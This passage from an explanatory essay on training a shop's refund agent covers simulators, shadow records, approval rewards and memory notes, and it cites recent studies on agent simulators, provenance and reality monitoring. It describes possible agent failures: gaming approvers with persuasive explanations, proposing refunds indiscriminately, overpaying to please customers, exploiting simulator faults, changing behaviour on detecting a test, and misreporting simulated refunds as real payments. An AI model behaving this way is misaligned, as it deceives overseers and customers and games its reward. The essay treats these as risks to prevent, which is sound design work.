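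Weak agents probably did worse because they took actions that were rare in the simulator's training data, which came entirely from GPT-4o's runs. In a SciWorld experiment with a smaller training set, the researchers replaced these with runs from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on replay rose from about half of its normal rate in the real environment to about four fifths of that rate. A refund simulator trained only on the work of experienced staff would have the same gap, because its data would not show what happens when somebody refunds the wrong order.

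*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, describes a recurring problem in which the agent explores situations outside the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies become increasingly unrealistic. Agents also adapt to simulated customers who are too cooperative. In one study in the survey, agents' success rates fell sharply when a user model trained on 384,000 real conversations replaced an ordinary chatbot playing the customer.

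One of the survey's remedies is to keep the simulated state in a database, which would have prevented the double refund above. Another is to score a simulator by whether the agent takes the same next action after the simulated reply as after the real one. This can catch errors that comparing the text might miss, such as a reply that matches Stripe's almost word for word but has "succeeded" instead of "pending".

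Before training on a successful simulated run, the shop can replay the run's actions on the payment test account and drop the run if they fail there. If the agent's score in the simulator keeps rising but its score on the replays does not, it is probably learning the simulator's faults, and training should stop. The shop should also keep some real tickets out of training, because an agent's score on tickets it has practised on is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones.

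### What shadow records teach

A shadow record contains the ticket, the agent's proposal, the staff's decision and its result. An agent can learn from it to choose as staff would. This is useful for a new agent that doesn't know the shop's habits, such as sending a spare part instead of a refund when a lamp is missing a screw.

But this is imitation, so the agent copies the staff's mistakes along with their good decisions. In the earlier example, the agent proposed 60 refunds in a week that staff didn't make. If the shop gives all 60 a reward of 0, it also penalises the refunds that were right. Yang adds that agents trained only on examples often do badly in situations the examples don't cover.

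Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log, but it can't supply the missing outcomes either. If staff have never refunded a claim without a photo, nothing in the log can correct an agent that overestimates the value of such refunds. Offline methods therefore have to use pessimistic estimates for actions that are rare in the log, which keeps the agent close to what staff already do. Yang also describes these methods as unstable and sensitive to their settings.

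The stand-in replies should not be treated as results in the training data. After three weeks, the shadow records would contain about 1,500 invented successes and no failed payments, and training on them would encourage the agent to promise customers their money.

### What approvals teach

An agent rewarded for approvals learns to propose what approvers accept, so what it learns depends on how well they judge proposals. If they reject 1% of correct proposals and 14% of incorrect ones, a correct refund gets an average reward of 0.99 and an incorrect one gets 0.86, so the reward only slightly favors correct refunds. If approvers instead reject 85% of incorrect proposals, the average reward for an incorrect refund falls to 0.15.

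The shop also has to decide how to score the agent when it proposes nothing. If only approved refunds count, a wrong refund scores 0.86 and a correct refusal scores zero, so the agent would learn to propose a refund on all 2,000 tickets. If rejections lose points and proposing nothing scores zero, it would learn to propose refunds only in obvious cases.

The agent can also raise its approval rate by writing more convincing explanations, whether or not the refund is justified. The safest approvals to train on are those a second reviewer confirmed without seeing the explanation. Edits are also worth keeping, because when a reviewer changes a refund from 40 dollars to 25, the agent can learn the right amount as well as that 40 was wrong. But the shop should exclude changes made by a program or by mistake.

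### What live actions teach

The agent can learn what a refund causes only from a confirmed live refund, and the shop still has to choose which result to reward. Stripe's "succeeded" status doesn't show whether the customer deserved the refund, only that the payment worked. If the reward is customer satisfaction, the agent will learn to overpay, because customers rarely complain about receiving too much. A reviewer's verdict combined with later disputes and repeat claims is slower but closer to what the shop wants. Actions with an unknown outcome get no reward until somebody has established what happened.

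The delay also causes a technical problem. Training methods such as GRPO assume that the agent being trained is nearly the same as the one that took the action. When it isn't, they weight each record by the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when it was taken. Yang points out that this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of updates since then. If each of 20 updates makes an action 10% more likely, the ratio reaches 6.7 (1.1²⁰), and a few old records can dominate the training or, if the method caps the ratio, contribute nothing.

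Every update restarts the safety record, so an agent that learned from each refund would never have a record long enough for promotion. It is more practical to collect live results for a few months and use them to correct the simulator, then train a new version in the simulator and on the confirmed records, freeze it, and send it through the stages.

### Notes that outlast a task

Many companies rent a model and can't train it. Their agent can still learn in a looser sense if it keeps notes. At the end of a ticket, the model writes a short summary, and the software stores it. When a similar ticket arrives, the software finds the summary and adds it to the prompt. The model itself hasn't changed, but the summary can affect what it does.

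This is how a made-up result can become a fact:

1. In a shadow run, the agent proposes a 40-dollar refund for the lamp, and the executor returns "refund succeeded" without sending anything.
2. The agent writes a note: "Refunded 40 dollars on order 2041."
3. The software stores the sentence without the transcript or the stage.
4. A month later, the agent is in live use, and the customer asks where the money is. The agent finds the note and answers that the shop has already paid. If the customer asks for the refund again, the agent refuses it as a duplicate.

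Summarizing can similarly turn a plan into a record of a completed action. "Will refund once the photo arrives" may be shortened to "refund, photo" and then become "refunded". The reverse mistake is more expensive, because an agent that mistakes a note about a real refund for one about a test may pay twice.

Mistaken general lessons are harder to catch because they contain no order number to look up. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes agents that condense their experience into rules, such as the need to hold a knife before slicing. These rules are useful on many later tasks, but only if the agent derived them correctly. After a week in a simple sandbox, a refund agent might conclude that "refunds arrive immediately" and repeat that to customers for months.

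### Can a model tell what it made up?

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for a person's ability to tell whether a memory comes from the outside world or from their own imagination. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models for a similar ability. In half of the trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and made up the second. The researchers then asked the model whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

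When asked about a word's source within the same trial, all six models identified their own words every time. In another experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about sources. They then identified only 47.6% of their own words correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 66.4% of the words they had been given.

Without feedback on their answers, the models on average got 38.5% of their own words right and 76.3% of the others. Most models could hardly tell the two apart and tended to answer "outside", though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was a clear exception. Feedback evened out the two averages but made one of the smallest models systematically give the wrong answer. After the delay, the models' stated confidence didn't indicate whether an answer was correct.

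It's unclear how much of this applies to a refund agent. The task was artificial, most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. The words were still in the same conversation, so the study didn't test notes carried over from earlier tasks. Ranjan and colleagues say it remains open whether the results extend to tool outputs. I would take the study as a reason not to rely on a model's own account of where a statement came from, but not as an estimate of how often a current agent gets it wrong.

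Better reality monitoring wouldn't solve the shop's main problem, because the stand-in reply did come from outside the model. An agent with a perfect memory for sources would correctly recall that the refund tool had returned a success message, but it would still be wrong about whether the money had been refunded. Only the executor has the information that the request was never sent, so the label has to come from the executor.

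*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, notes that a record, such as a false memory, can influence an action without supporting it. If the agent refuses a refund because of the note about order 2041, the log should show that the note influenced the refusal, but shouldn't list it as evidence that the shop had paid. The survey also finds that no benchmark in its catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance, so a shop can't choose a memory product by its score on such a benchmark.

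### Rules for a memory that spans several stages

The simplest protection when the agent writes notes is to keep results out of them. The agent may note what the customer said and what it proposed, but the software stores the action's identifier instead of "refunded 40 dollars". When the agent later reads the note, the software looks up that action in the log and inserts its current state. If the bank has since returned the money, the agent sees that too.

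Each stage should also have its own store of notes, and the live agent should have no access to the others. A note moves to the live store only after somebody has checked that it holds for the real system. This is how the rule would work for a lamp refund that the agent issued only in the sandbox:

| Note from the simulated run | Where it came from | What the shop does with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunded 40 dollars on order 2041" | The stand-in payment system | Keeps the simulated action in the log and deletes the note |
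| "The customer accepts vouchers" | A model playing the customer | Deletes it |
| "Refunds arrive immediately" | A shortcut in the sandbox | Deletes it and adds pending refunds to the sandbox |
| "The refund tool needs the payment number, not the order number" | The tool's error message | Moves it to the live store once a live call has confirmed it |
| "Breakage claims need a photo" | The shop's own rules | Moves it to the live store with a link to the rule |

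The executor should write the label, and the label should be a full sentence that the model will read along with the note, such as "Simulated on 3 March; no money was sent." A code in a separate database field won't help if the software puts only the text into the prompt. If a program condenses nine confirmed refunds and one simulated refund into a single lesson, the lesson should carry the label "partly simulated", because nobody can tell afterwards which records it is based on.

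An agent can infer from such labels that it is in a test, which might change its behaviour. The separate stores mostly avoid this. In shadow execution, the shop can discard the agent's notes about results after each run. On the next run, it can let the agent read the real order record, which shows what staff did.

The agent shouldn't pay, refuse or promise money based on a note alone, however good the labels are. If a note mentions an earlier refund, that is only a reason to look up the payment in Stripe, which the executor should do before every refund anyway.

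Unlike the log, notes can be deleted, and the shop will need to delete them fairly often. At promotion, it deletes every note it hasn't checked. When an engineer finds a fault in the simulator, the shop must delete all lessons from runs with that version, including summaries that drew on them. To find them all, it needs each note to list the runs behind it. If the shop finds "refunds arrive immediately" in the live store and can't trace it to the sandbox, it can delete that one sentence but can't find the other notes from the same run.
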